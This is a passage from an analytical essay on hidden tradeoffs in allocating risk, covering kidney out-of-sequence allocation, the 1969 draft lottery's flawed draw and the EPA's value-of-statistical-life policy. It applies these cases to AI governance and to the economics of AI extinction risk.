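When a procurement organisation passes over a patient, it enters a code for the reason. Three codes clearly mark an out-of-sequence allocation, and two others mean "other, specify" and allow a typed explanation. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* examined all American transplants of kidneys from deceased donors between 2021 and 2023 for cases where staff had chosen "other" but typed an explanation that plainly described skipping the list. There were 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Five organisations accounted for 66%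 of the 2023 cases.

Counting only the three standard codes would therefore miss about one case in eight. The true share was probably larger, since the method detects a case only if staff typed an honest explanation. Current and former employees told The New York Times that they entered "time constraints" even when it was false, or made open offers by phone and left the details out of the computer system. HRSA (2025) raised another problem in December 2025. When a hospital accepted a kidney for one patient and then gave it to another, the procurement organisation typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no", recording a refusal that never happened.

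Some of this may have been carelessness, and the coding study can't show what staff intended. Their intent made little difference to skipped patients, who couldn't have seen the codes. Regulators had known since 2022 that skipping was rising. The network's oversight committee, made up largely of transplant doctors and procurement officials, closed more than 99.5% of the cases it reviewed without action.

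### Did skipping save organs?

Procurement organisations defend the practice as a way to stop organs going to waste. Dorrie Dils, president of their association, conceded to The New York Times that organisations doing this depart from the list people think they follow, but said the practice showed how desperate they were to get each organ transplanted. If that is right, the exceptions give up some fairness to save some lives and aren't favouritism. This is a tragic tradeoff that many people might accept.

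Ashlagi and Roth, market-design economists at Stanford, argue in *Out of Sequence Offers* (2026) that it is sometimes right to speed up the placement of an organ that may soon become unusable. They cite evidence that such organs can be identified early. About 28% of kidneys go unused when no hospital has refused them for several patients at once. That share is 35% after one such refusal before surgeons recover the organ, and 88% after five. A rule that kept offering repeatedly refused kidneys to one patient at a time would waste many of them.

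But organisations also skipped the list for good organs. In 2024, 37% of the kidneys they allocated out of sequence had above-average quality scores. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* notes that the share of organs going unused rose along with skipping. This doesn't prove that skipping failed to reduce waste, because organisations were also recovering more poor-quality organs, and waste might have risen further without skipping.

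Yu and colleagues made a better comparison by studying 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated by the list and the other out of sequence, because most donors give two kidneys of similar quality.

| | Followed the list | Skipped the list |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list (median) | 9 | 462 |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any (median) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Hours the kidney spent in cold storage (median) | 19.4 | 24.1 |
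| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

In these cases, only about 14% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had accepted the first, although an organisation worried about waste might be expected to offer it both. Organisations also began skipping places on the list much sooner, with the first skip typically coming after 393 places in 2020 and after 28 in 2024.

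The comparison has gaps. One kidney of a pair can be damaged, a hospital may not want to risk a second kidney from the same donor, and the extra hours in storage may be a cause of the skipping as well as a result. The study also covers only transplanted kidneys, so it can't count any that skipping saved from being discarded. It does show that poor donor quality can't explain many of these cases. Recipients of the two groups of kidneys survived about equally well, so skipping didn't lead to better outcomes either. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study at the University of Wisconsin, also found similar survival after four years and no difference in recipients' race. It had no records of why any of the kidneys were allocated out of sequence.

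Several employees said they logged an open offer only if the organ found a recipient, which made open offers look more successful than they were. This gap in the records undermines the defence more than any single figure, because an organisation that doesn't record its failures can't show that its exceptions save lives, even if they do. The New York Times counted more than 1,200 people who died over five years after coming near the top of a list and being passed over. Some of their doctors would have refused the organ, and every transplanted organ went to somebody else, so the net effect was not a loss of 1,200 lives, and nobody knows what it was.

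### After the exposure

The New York Times published its investigation in February 2025. HRSA, which had seen a summary of the findings, said that procurement organisations should not be allowed to ignore the lists and ordered closer oversight. In August its parent department, HHS, said that "transparency is how we earn trust" as it launched a public dashboard that shows out-of-sequence allocation by organisation and over time (HHS, 2025).

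He and colleagues report that the share of kidneys allocated out of sequence fell from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the following year. The dashboard can't account for all of this, since it appeared only two months before the second year ended. Those two months alone could have lowered the year's average that far only if skipping had stopped entirely. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives a figure of 15.2% for June, before the launch. He and colleagues see a turning point after the August measures, but the new quality formula, the press coverage and HRSA's earlier order may all have contributed.

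Skipping became less common for every category of kidney except the worst, where it stayed at about 30%. The share of recovered kidneys that surgeons used rose from about 70% to 72%. If the exceptions had been saving many kidneys from being discarded, cutting them should have lowered that share. The new formula may again explain part of the change, but the organisations seem to have dropped the exceptions that were hardest to defend and kept the easiest.

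Another fear is that exposure would frighten donors away. Thousands of Americans did take their names off donor registries in 2025, but the timing suggests they were reacting to reports of patients who showed signs of life before a planned organ retrieval, rather than to the news about the lists. An earlier wave of removals came in October 2024, after reports that a Kentucky team had prepared to take organs from a man who showed signs of life. In the week after that coverage, about 170 people a day left the national registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. The largest wave followed articles in July 2025 about other such patients. Removals from the national registry rose by 700%, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* (2026), and more than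 4,200 people left the Texas registry in a single week.

None of these accounts describes a comparable wave of removals after the February investigation. KFF Health News notes that no complete national data on removals exist, so a small wave could have gone unnoticed, and the news about the lists may have made people readier to believe the worst in July. Still, the difference makes sense, because someone who fears that surgeons will operate too early can protect herself by leaving the registry, whereas leaving because the list is unfair protects nobody and mostly hurts the people waiting on it.

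Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, while living donors rose by about 100, so kidney transplants also fell, by 116. Transplants of all organs still rose, from 48,150 to just over 49,000 (AP, 2026). The Kidney Transplant Collaborative, a non-profit that campaigns for more living donation, did the analysis and attributed the decline to the reports about patients with signs of life. But the decline began in June, before the July articles and in the same month as a critical Senate investigation.

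Registry removals can't have directly caused much of the fall in donors. About 1% of Americans die each year, and by a commonly cited estimate only three deaths in 1,000 happen in a way that allows organ donation. If 100,000 people had removed their names, there would have been about three fewer donors a year, against an actual fall of 663. Families who refused consent at the bedside could have had a much larger effect. So could procurement organisations that became more careful about which patients they approached, an explanation the Kidney Transplant Collaborative itself suggests. If extra care explains most of the fall, some of the missing transplants resulted from efforts to avoid endangering living patients rather than from a loss of trust.

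### Unannounced exceptions in AI rules

The network's ranking could pass a demanding publicity test. Its criteria were public, people argued about them, and the network sometimes changed them. But in 2024 an exception to the ranking decided who got a kidney in about one case in five, and patients didn't know about it. An open rule with unannounced exceptions is a concealed tradeoff. It may be worse than no published rule, because patients who trust the list have no reason to ask questions or to try another hospital, as Screws did.

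AI developers can easily end up in the same position. Suppose the ambulance service publishes a rule that its system sends help to the most urgent caller first, and the government then starts grading the service on average response time. Managers let dispatchers override the system when an ambulance would have to travel far, so that it can answer two closer calls instead. This might save lives, but people in remote villages would still believe that the most urgent caller comes first, and the log might list only "operational reasons" for the overrides. A company does much the same if it promises to finish certain safety tests before every release and then lets an executive waive them to meet a launch date.

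Banning exceptions would waste kidneys and could waste ambulances, but exceptions can be written into the rule. Ashlagi and Roth propose a list that the computer reorders after each refusal, using new information about the organ, so that a failing kidney moves quickly towards patients who would take it and nobody has to skip anyone by phone. Britain already has a public fast track, which offers a kidney to all its transplant centres at once after a few refusals. That is easier with 12 centres than with America's 200 or more. HRSA's working group has drafted an American procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, which will go out for public comment, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

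The equivalent for an AI system would be to publish the grounds for an override, record the reason for each override before the outcome is known, and publish how often staff use each ground. The frequency matters because a reader can accept an exception for 1% of cases but reject it for 18%. Someone who doesn't benefit from the overrides should check the log, since the transplant network's committee of insiders objected to almost none of the overrides it reviewed.

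Software also creates exceptions that nobody wrote down. A system trained on old calls might rank callers with certain accents too low, even though its developer truthfully says it was built to rank by urgency. An override log would not show this, because no dispatcher overrides anything. The developer could find the exception only by comparing the system's rankings with the published rule for each group of callers. A developer who finds such an exception and leaves it out of the published rule is concealing it.

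## Chance: the draft lottery

Unlike the kidney ranking, a lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so there are no criteria to dispute and nobody has to compare one life with another. The United States used both approaches to draft men during the Vietnam War. Until 1969, officials chose soldiers largely by deciding which men would be more useful at home. That December, they began choosing by lottery, drawing birthdays from a glass bowl.

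A lottery sacrifices something whenever people in the pool differ in a way that matters. In the earlier case of one ambulance and two callers, the first caller has a 60% chance of surviving if it comes and the second has a 20% chance. Sending it to the first caller saves 0.6 lives on average. Tossing a coin treats the callers equally but saves only 0.4. A dispatcher could compromise by making the first caller three times as likely to get the ambulance, which saves 0.5, but that again requires comparing them.

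A lottery also settles only the second-order question. The Defense Department decided how many men it wanted, and the draft decided which ones.

### Deferments and "channeling"

The Selective Service System, the agency that ran the draft, worked through more than four thousand local boards. Each board sorted its registered men into 18 classes, some of which, such as the one for students, deferred service. TIME reported the agency's 1966 terms for some 1,750,000 college men. An undergraduate could keep his deferment by scoring 70 out of 100 on a test. Otherwise he had to rank in the top half of the men in his college class as a freshman, the top two-thirds as a sophomore or the top three-quarters as a junior.

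Deferring one man meant drafting another. Henig (1967) explains in *On the Manpower Channelers* that the Selective Service divided each national call among the states, and then among the local boards, in proportion to how many men each had classed as available. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 men of draft age, with 700 deferred in the first, mostly as students, and 200 in the second. If the towns must send 110 men between them, the first sends 30 of its 300 available men and the second sends 80 of its 800. Without deferments, each would have sent 55.

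According to *Rough Draft* (Rutenberg 2019), officials did this because they believed that college-educated men could do more against communism as civilians than as soldiers. In an April 1965 memo explaining the policy, which they called "channeling", agency officials wrote that supplying soldiers was a small task compared with "developing more effective human beings in the national interest". The threat of losing his deferment was meant to push a man into a useful degree and then a useful job. They called this "the American or indirect way of achieving what is done by direction" in other countries.

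The memo was part of an orientation kit and seems to have been written for people who worked with the system, but it wasn't secret. When The New York Review of Books quoted it at length in April 1967, a footnote named the Washington office that supplied copies. Hardly anyone had asked for one until that January, when Henig published extracts in the newspaper of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical student group. *Spring 1967*, a history of the group, calls the article a bombshell on campuses and quotes one of its leaders, Greg Calvert, saying that nobody in SDS had bothered to read the agency's material before. By that summer, activists had set up some sixty anti-draft unions.

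Students already knew that good grades protected them from the draft, but they learned from the memo that officials intended the anxiety. The men drafted in their place had less information, because they could not tell from an induction order that their town's quota was high partly because another town's sons were at college. Henig also complained that local boards sent questions to the state director, who sent them to the national director, who sent them back. The tradeoff therefore stayed obscure to the people who bore it, even though anyone could request the reasoning by mail.

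In a January 1967 poll, about 80% of college students wanted to keep their deferments, but support from the people the policy favoured didn't make its ranking legitimate.

### The draw of December 1969

The National Advisory Commission on Selective Service's *In Pursuit of Equity* (1967) stated the problem in its subtitle, "Who Serves When Not All Serve?" The commission recommended random selection and an end to most student deferments. President Lyndon Johnson then told Congress that, for men "in like circumstances", only a "Fair And Impartial Random" system came close to complete fairness. Congress barred him from starting one without its approval. In 1969, Richard Nixon persuaded Congress to lift the bar.

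On 1 December officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, on live television. Men would be called up in the order their birthdays were drawn, so those born on 14 September, who got number 1, would go first.

The problem began the weekend before the televised drawing, when two officials filled the capsules, according to an account reprinted in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971). They put the January capsules into a box, pushed them aside with a cardboard divider, added the February capsules, and pushed the two groups together. They did the same with each later month, so the January capsules were mixed eleven times and the December capsules only once. One official shook the box a few times and carried it upstairs. At the drawing, they poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

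In a fair draw, each month's numbers would average about 183.5, give or take some luck. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2020), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army*, give the averages that Fienberg published:

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
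| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

The average draft number is above 183.5 for each of the first six months and below it for each of the last six. Starr (1997, *Nonrandom Risk*) finds a correlation of −0.226 between a man's birthday and his number, which is modest but far too large to be luck. He also finds that 109 of the 183 dates in the second half of the year came up in the first half of the draw, compared with 74 of the 183 dates in the first half of the year. A fair draw would produce a gap that wide less than once in 2,000 tries.

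Officials had a warning from the 1940 draft lottery. Their predecessors poured numbered capsules into the bowl in lots of about a hundred, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Fienberg describes two Chicago professors who pointed this out at the time, and the director of Selective Service conceded it in his report to the president.

The 1969 draw's bias against men born in December was less troubling than the deferments, which protected the same sort of men year after year. The draw wasn't rigged, and nobody could have said beforehand which months would suffer. The official who poured the capsules didn't know which end of the box he had poured from, and if he had used the other end, men born early in the year might have been called first. But the president had ordered a random selection, and anyone who knew how the capsules lay could have exploited the flaw.

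Outsiders caught the mistake quickly because the results were public, whereas kidney patients who were passed over had no such figures to check. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported on 16 December that four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the skew by averaging the numbers for each month. A Selective Service spokesman denied that the draw was skewed. Three days earlier, a White House aide had described the flaw in a memo to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who passed it on to Nixon, but the spokesman may not have known. The agency still used the 1969 numbers to call men in 1970, but it redesigned the next draw within seven months.

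The statistician John Tukey led the group that advised on correcting the lottery. He argued that people can tell whether a draw was random only by understanding the process, not by looking at one result. He also suggested combining two sources of chance. If two people each toss a coin and bet on whether the coins match, the odds are even as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. For the draw of July 1970, officials loaded dates into one drum and numbers into another, both in an order taken from tables of random numbers, and turned the drums for an hour. Starr finds no bias in the result.

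Tukey thought tables of random numbers were better than any bowl, but he kept a bowl in his plan because the public could watch it. The public could also watch the 1969 draw, but not the weekend's work with the cardboard divider.

### What a low number did to a man's politics

The lottery also gave researchers a natural experiment, because chance had exposed some men to the war and spared others who were otherwise similar. Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, used a survey of high school seniors interviewed in 1965 and again in 1973. Among 260 men, those with low numbers had become more antiwar, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than those with high numbers. They were also more likely to have dropped the party they supported as teenagers. Military service doesn't explain the difference, so the threat of being drafted seems to have been enough. The effect appeared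 only among men who had been heading for college, whom deferments had been protecting.

The 1969 draw wasn't properly random, but *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers* (2017) defends using its numbers in research. The flaw would mislead researchers only if men's politics already differed by birth month, which is hard to believe.

How long the change lasted is less certain. The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal* described the shift towards the Democrats as permanent. But Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, read the same study as showing that the effect had subsided by the men's 1982 and 1997 interviews. The men's low opinion of the Vietnam War did last. In a much larger survey of white men, Green and Hyman-Metzger found little lasting change in party or vote, so "permanent" is probably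 too strong.

### Is chance a fair way to choose?

The best argument for a lottery is that losing implies no judgment of a man's worth. A man drafted by lottery was unlucky, but no board had decided that the country could spare him. He also couldn't lose out to someone with better connections. When draft boards made the decisions, according to The New York Review of Books, a Peace Corps volunteer could get a deferment in New York and an induction order in Kansas.

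The obvious objection to a lottery is that it ignores differences people care about, as the two callers show. In *The Case Against Admissions Lotteries*, Zwick (2021) similarly objects to allocating college places by lot, which she considers appealing in theory and useless in practice. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether the chooser has good grounds for comparing people. A hospital has evidence about who will survive an operation, but the draft agency was guessing which twenty-year-olds would turn out to be valuable, and its guesses mostly favoured men whose families could send them to college.

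A lottery's fairness also depends on who is in the pool. The phrase "in like circumstances" in Johnson's message left someone to decide which circumstances counted. Green and Hyman-Metzger estimate that having his number called raised a man's chance of serving by 17 percentage points if he was born between 1950 and 1952. For men born between 1944 and 1949, the figure was about 2 points, largely because many of them had already enlisted or obtained deferments under the old system.

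In 1967, more than two years before the draw, reviewers in The New York Review of Books thought that a lottery would make the war easier to continue, since it would remove the most embarrassing inequities while threatening only a random fraction of the young. They worried that people would argue about how to choose soldiers and forget to ask whether to send them. The lottery did put articulate college men at risk, and Erikson and Stoker found that those with low numbers opposed the war more than those with high ones. This gap could mean that low numbers turned men against the war, which would count against the reviewers, or that high numbers let men stop worrying about it, which would support them.

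### Releasing an AI system by lot

An AI developer could use chance too. Suppose the ambulance service from the earlier example covers 100 similar districts and picks 50 by lottery to use the emergency-call system for a year, while the rest keep human dispatchers. By the earlier figures, the system would prevent 50 deaths in its districts and cause 15. Nobody could accuse the service of testing the system on the poor. Because the districts were chosen at random, a difference in deaths between the two groups would also be evidence about the system.

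The evidence may be weaker than it sounds. If 10,000 callers die each year nationwide, about 5,000 would die in each half, and luck could easily make the halves differ by 100, while the system's net effect is only 35. The service could get a clearer answer by having both the system and the human dispatchers rank every call in all 100 districts, with only one of them in charge in each district, and counting deaths only among callers whom the two rank differently. If 300 such callers a year would die with human dispatchers in charge everywhere, there would be about 150 deaths in the half run by humans and 115 in the half run by the system. Luck typically accounts for a gap of about 16 (the square root of 150 + 115), so a gap of 35 would be evidence of a real effect.

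Tukey's coins help with the draw. The developer and an outside inspector could each seal a number in an envelope and use the sum to pick the districts, so that neither could steer the result alone. The service should also refuse to let well-connected districts opt out, because that would recreate draft deferments.

Even a perfect draw would leave some people worse off by design. In the version where people with certain accents make up 20 of the 30 callers killed and only 5 of the 100 saved, a draw halves the number of them exposed in the first year. They still bear most of the deaths in the chosen districts, because the lottery randomises who gets the system, not whom its mistakes kill.

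A lottery also cannot make the first-order decision of whether to start with 50 districts, five or none, and how many deaths should end the trial. Someone has to make that decision and answer for it. Starting with five districts instead of 50 would reduce expected deaths in the first year from 15 to 1.5, but would produce much weaker evidence.

A lottery can't distribute a harm that would fall on everyone. Suppose a model could help one of its users start a pandemic. A developer might give it to a random 1% of applicants, but the virus would spread beyond them. If each of a million users had a one in 100 million chance of causing the disaster, releasing the model to only 10,000 of them would cut the total risk from about 1% to 0.01%. That reduction comes entirely from having fewer users, not from choosing them at random, and vetting them would probably be safer.

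The developer wouldn't learn much about this risk from the trial either. When something has never happened in n tries, a common statistical rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 users and no disaster, the developer could rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a release to a million users would lead to about 300 disasters.

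## Putting a price on a statistical life

Officials can use a lottery to decide which districts get an AI system, but not to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for its benefits. American agencies face this kind of first-order decision whenever they write a safety rule, and they often use a price to help make it. That price, the value of a statistical life (VSL), is the money a population would give up for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

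Suppose each of a million people would pay $117 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $117 million, and the cut would prevent ten expected deaths, so each prevented death is worth $11.7 million to them. Dividing one person's payment by that person's risk reduction gives the same answer:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $117 ÷ 0.00001 = $11.7 million

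The VSL works like an exchange rate between money and small risks. Nobody in this example has agreed to die for $11.7 million, or said that a neighbour's life is worth that much. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a 2026 report by economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, says the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life".

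### Wages, helmets and surveys

Economists estimate the VSL either from what people do or from what they say. The first method often uses wages. Suppose two jobs are alike, except that one kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,200 more. Workers who take the dangerous job accept $1,200 for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $12 million. Economists can make similar estimates from what people pay extra for safer cars or bicycle helmets.

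Real jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so it is hard to tell how much of the wage compensates for the risk. Workers may also not know how dangerous the job is, or may have no better offer. A roofer who takes a risky job for very little extra pay because he needs the rent will look, in the data, like someone who places little value on reducing his risk of death.

Surveys avoid that problem by describing a risk and asking people what they would pay to reduce it. They can cover risks that no employer pays for, such as dirty air, but the payments are hypothetical and the probabilities are hard to grasp. If people offer $117 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same amount to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000, the second offer implies a VSL half as large.

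Because each method has flaws, agencies rely on reviews of many studies. The most recent large review, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compared 277 studies from 49 countries. The Department of Transportation now uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its first figure, in 1993, was $2.5 million, according to the department's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Inflation alone would have raised that to about $5.6 million. Newer studies and higher incomes explain most of the remaining increase.

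The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long valued a statistical life at a central figure of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. By these figures, a measure costing $13 million per death prevented would have been worth taking to improve road safety but not to reduce smokestack emissions.

### Older people, children and the price

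Since older people have fewer years left to lose, an agency might place a lower value on preventing their deaths. In the early 2000s, some EPA analyses of air pollution included an alternative calculation that valued preventing the death of someone under 70 at $3.7 million and of someone over 70 at $2.3 million, or 37% less.

The adjustment mattered because polluted air mostly kills older people. Suppose a rule would prevent 1,000 deaths, 800 of them among people over 70. With one price for everybody, the benefit is $3.7 billion. With the discount it is 800 × $2.3 million + 200 × $3.7 million, or about $2.6 billion, so the benefits of a rule that cost $3 billion would no longer exceed its cost. Critics called the adjustment the "senior death discount". After protests from older people, the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, announced in May 2003 that the agency would stop using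 it.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission later moved in the other direction, adopting guidance in 2024 that counted a child's death as twice an adult's and valued a child's life as high as $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because it expected lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Counting children double is arithmetically the same as counting adults at half price, but it sounds much kinder.

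Setting a single price for everyone treats a rule that gives a thousand people a few extra months as equal to one that gives a thousand people fifty extra years. An agency that adjusts the price for age is making a second-order decision about whose deaths matter more, and so is an agency that refuses to adjust it, because it has decided to treat all deaths equally.

### The EPA stops pricing clean air

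Fine particles (PM2.5, no more than 2.5 micrometres across) contribute to heart and lung disease, and reducing them has accounted for most of the measured benefits of federal regulation for decades. When the EPA tightened its limit on them in 2024, it projected in a press release that the change would bring up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. That is about $10 million per death avoided, so most of the total must have come from the VSL.

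In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It announced this in a rule on gas turbines, saying it had given the public "a false sense of precision" about those benefits. It would not resume until it was confident enough in its models, though it would still count the emissions. The policy covers every proposal from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

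The agency had other objections to its old method. It questioned whether cutting particles below the national air quality standard does any measurable good. It also complained that many rules got most of their benefits from reducing fine particles or ozone, even when they targeted another pollutant.

Arnold &amp; Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, quotes fierce reactions, including "repulsive" and the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars". The headline is misleading about the law. The Clean Air Act mostly requires the EPA to set limits based on what protects health or what technology can achieve, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs when it sets the national air quality standards. The dollar comparison comes from presidential orders dating back to the 1970s and 1980s, which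 no court will enforce. The EPA didn't base the turbine limits on any price for a life.

The politics have also reversed. When the Reagan administration demanded cost-benefit analysis, supporters of regulation objected that nobody could price health. In 1985 The Washington Post ran a story about workplace safety under the headline "What's a Life Worth?" Since then the estimated benefits of clean air have become very large, so supporters of regulation now defend the prices and opponents attack them.

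Resources for the Future answers each of the EPA's reasons. On uncertainty, it points out that the EPA's software already produced ranges as well as single figures, and that the agency published separate estimates from two leading studies rather than averaging them. The national standard is a policy decision about acceptable risk, and the agency found in its own reviews no level below which fine particles stop killing people. Benefits from reducing pollutants that a rule doesn't target are still benefits. When Congress lowered the speed limit to 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel, fewer people died on the roads.

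Its strongest point is about costs, which the EPA still estimated in dollars. EPA (2026) estimated, to three significant digits, that the tighter turbine limits would cost $5.68 million in 2032. Yet the agency lacked data on the equipment that smaller turbines would need, so it used the price of a different technology and conceded that its cost estimates were probably too high. It also assumed that companies would keep building turbines at the 2020 to 2024 rate, while noting that data centres were increasing demand. If this kind of uncertainty rules out a dollar figure for lives, it should rule one out for costs too.

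*Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) agrees with the agency that the old methods exaggerated the benefits, but argues that the agency can't stop counting them altogether.

### False precision or a hidden tradeoff?

An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" the effect on health. That is true in principle. Arnold & Porter ask how much it matters whether an agency compares a rule's cost with the number of deaths avoided or with the dollar value of those deaths. An agency that published only the cost and the number of deaths would still show the tradeoff, and readers could decide whether the rule was worth its cost.

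But the EPA stopped estimating the number of deaths as well as their dollar value. Its turbine analysis reports a net reduction of 15 to 296 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2032 and describes the health effects in words. Few readers can convert tons of nitrogen oxides into deaths. By this report's definition, the tradeoff is concealed even though the agency announced its new policy openly, because readers of future rules will see exactly what industry saves but not who is harmed.

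An agency puts a price on a life even when it doesn't state one. If it rejects a filter that would cost $50 million a year and prevent ten deaths a year, it has decided that preventing a death isn't worth $5 million.

The complaint about precision has some force, because a single figure such as $46 billion looks much more certain than it is. Giving a range fixes that, and even a very wide range can settle the question. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and would prevent between 50 and 400 deaths. The cost per death prevented is then between $250,000 and $2 million, well below any VSL that an American agency uses, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the rule would prevent only 5 to 40 deaths, the cost per death prevented is between $2.5 million and $20 million. The decision could then reasonably go either way, and people should know that. Without the estimate, they can't tell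 which case they are in.

Outsiders can fill the gap. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and in September it rolled back those for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published that November, estimates that these changes and a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. For the power plant rule, it values the lost health benefits at more than double the savings the EPA claimed. But the EPA doesn't have to answer a research institute's estimate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, the public could also use the official figures to hold the government to account.

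### Using the price on AI

The VSL could be useful for ordinary AI risks. In the ambulance example, hiring four times as many testers would get the tested system into use nine months earlier. At a net 90 lives saved a year, that would save 67.5 more lives, worth about $790 million at $11.7 million each. Unless the extra testers cost more than that, the developer should hire them. Using the VSL here makes it harder to justify spending too little on testing, although Viscusi's jurors might still punish the developer for doing the calculation.

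In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same method to the possibility that AI kills everyone. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than America's yearly output per head of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones grants that nobody has shown this was the right amount.

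Spending may not eliminate the whole 1% risk, so Jones models how much to spend. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Each extra dollar people give up also hurts them more than the last. Jones leaves out the value of future generations, yet the best amount to spend is still 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. When he ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

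The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of $100,000. By the formula in his January 2025 draft, spending 15.8% for ten years would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If avoiding a full percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 a person, avoiding a third of a point is worth about $33,000. But 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years comes to about $134,000. The draft appears to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years were counted, even the first dollar spent would return only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend at the baseline would be zero.

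That doesn't refute Jones's broader case, because the figure for how well spending works is a guess. Spending 1% of GDP for a year would cost $850 a person. At $10 million a life, that would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0085 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the 1% risk. The first projects in a neglected field could plausibly do that well. The argument then depends on how much safety research reduces the risk per dollar, which the VSL doesn't measure.

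### Chevalier's asteroids

Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, accepts that society should spend much more on AI risk but doubts that the VSL measures what people would actually pay. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that to use the VSL, Jones must assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person. People might think extinction is much worse, since it would also end everything they hoped to leave behind, but they might not.

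She looks for evidence in asteroid defence, which also protects against a small chance of a very large loss. She estimates the yearly risk of an asteroid that would devastate the United States at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by about 1.2 in 100,000, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. The programme cost around $3 billion over that time, or about $750,000 per expected death prevented. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would justify over the same ten years.

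This could mean that people care less about extinction than the VSL implies. But in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests that people may want the protection but be unable to judge whether the government is buying enough. That problem is worse for AI, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. For both risks, a low budget is weak evidence of how much a government should spend.

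Her other objection is about who benefits. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic mostly protects themselves, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. If the United States slowed its own AI development for safety, a poorer country that badly wanted the economic benefits might even speed up.

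### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones asks how much to pay to reduce a risk that people already face. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk to accept in the first place. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity between two futures. Without advanced AI taking over the economy, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at the start. If W₀ is the total wellbeing in the safe future and W₁ the total in the fast one when nobody dies, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p) × W₁. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

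p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

In their baseline, p is 0.28%. That assumes that the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year and has a "risk aversion" of 1.5, a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Changing it changes the answer enormously:

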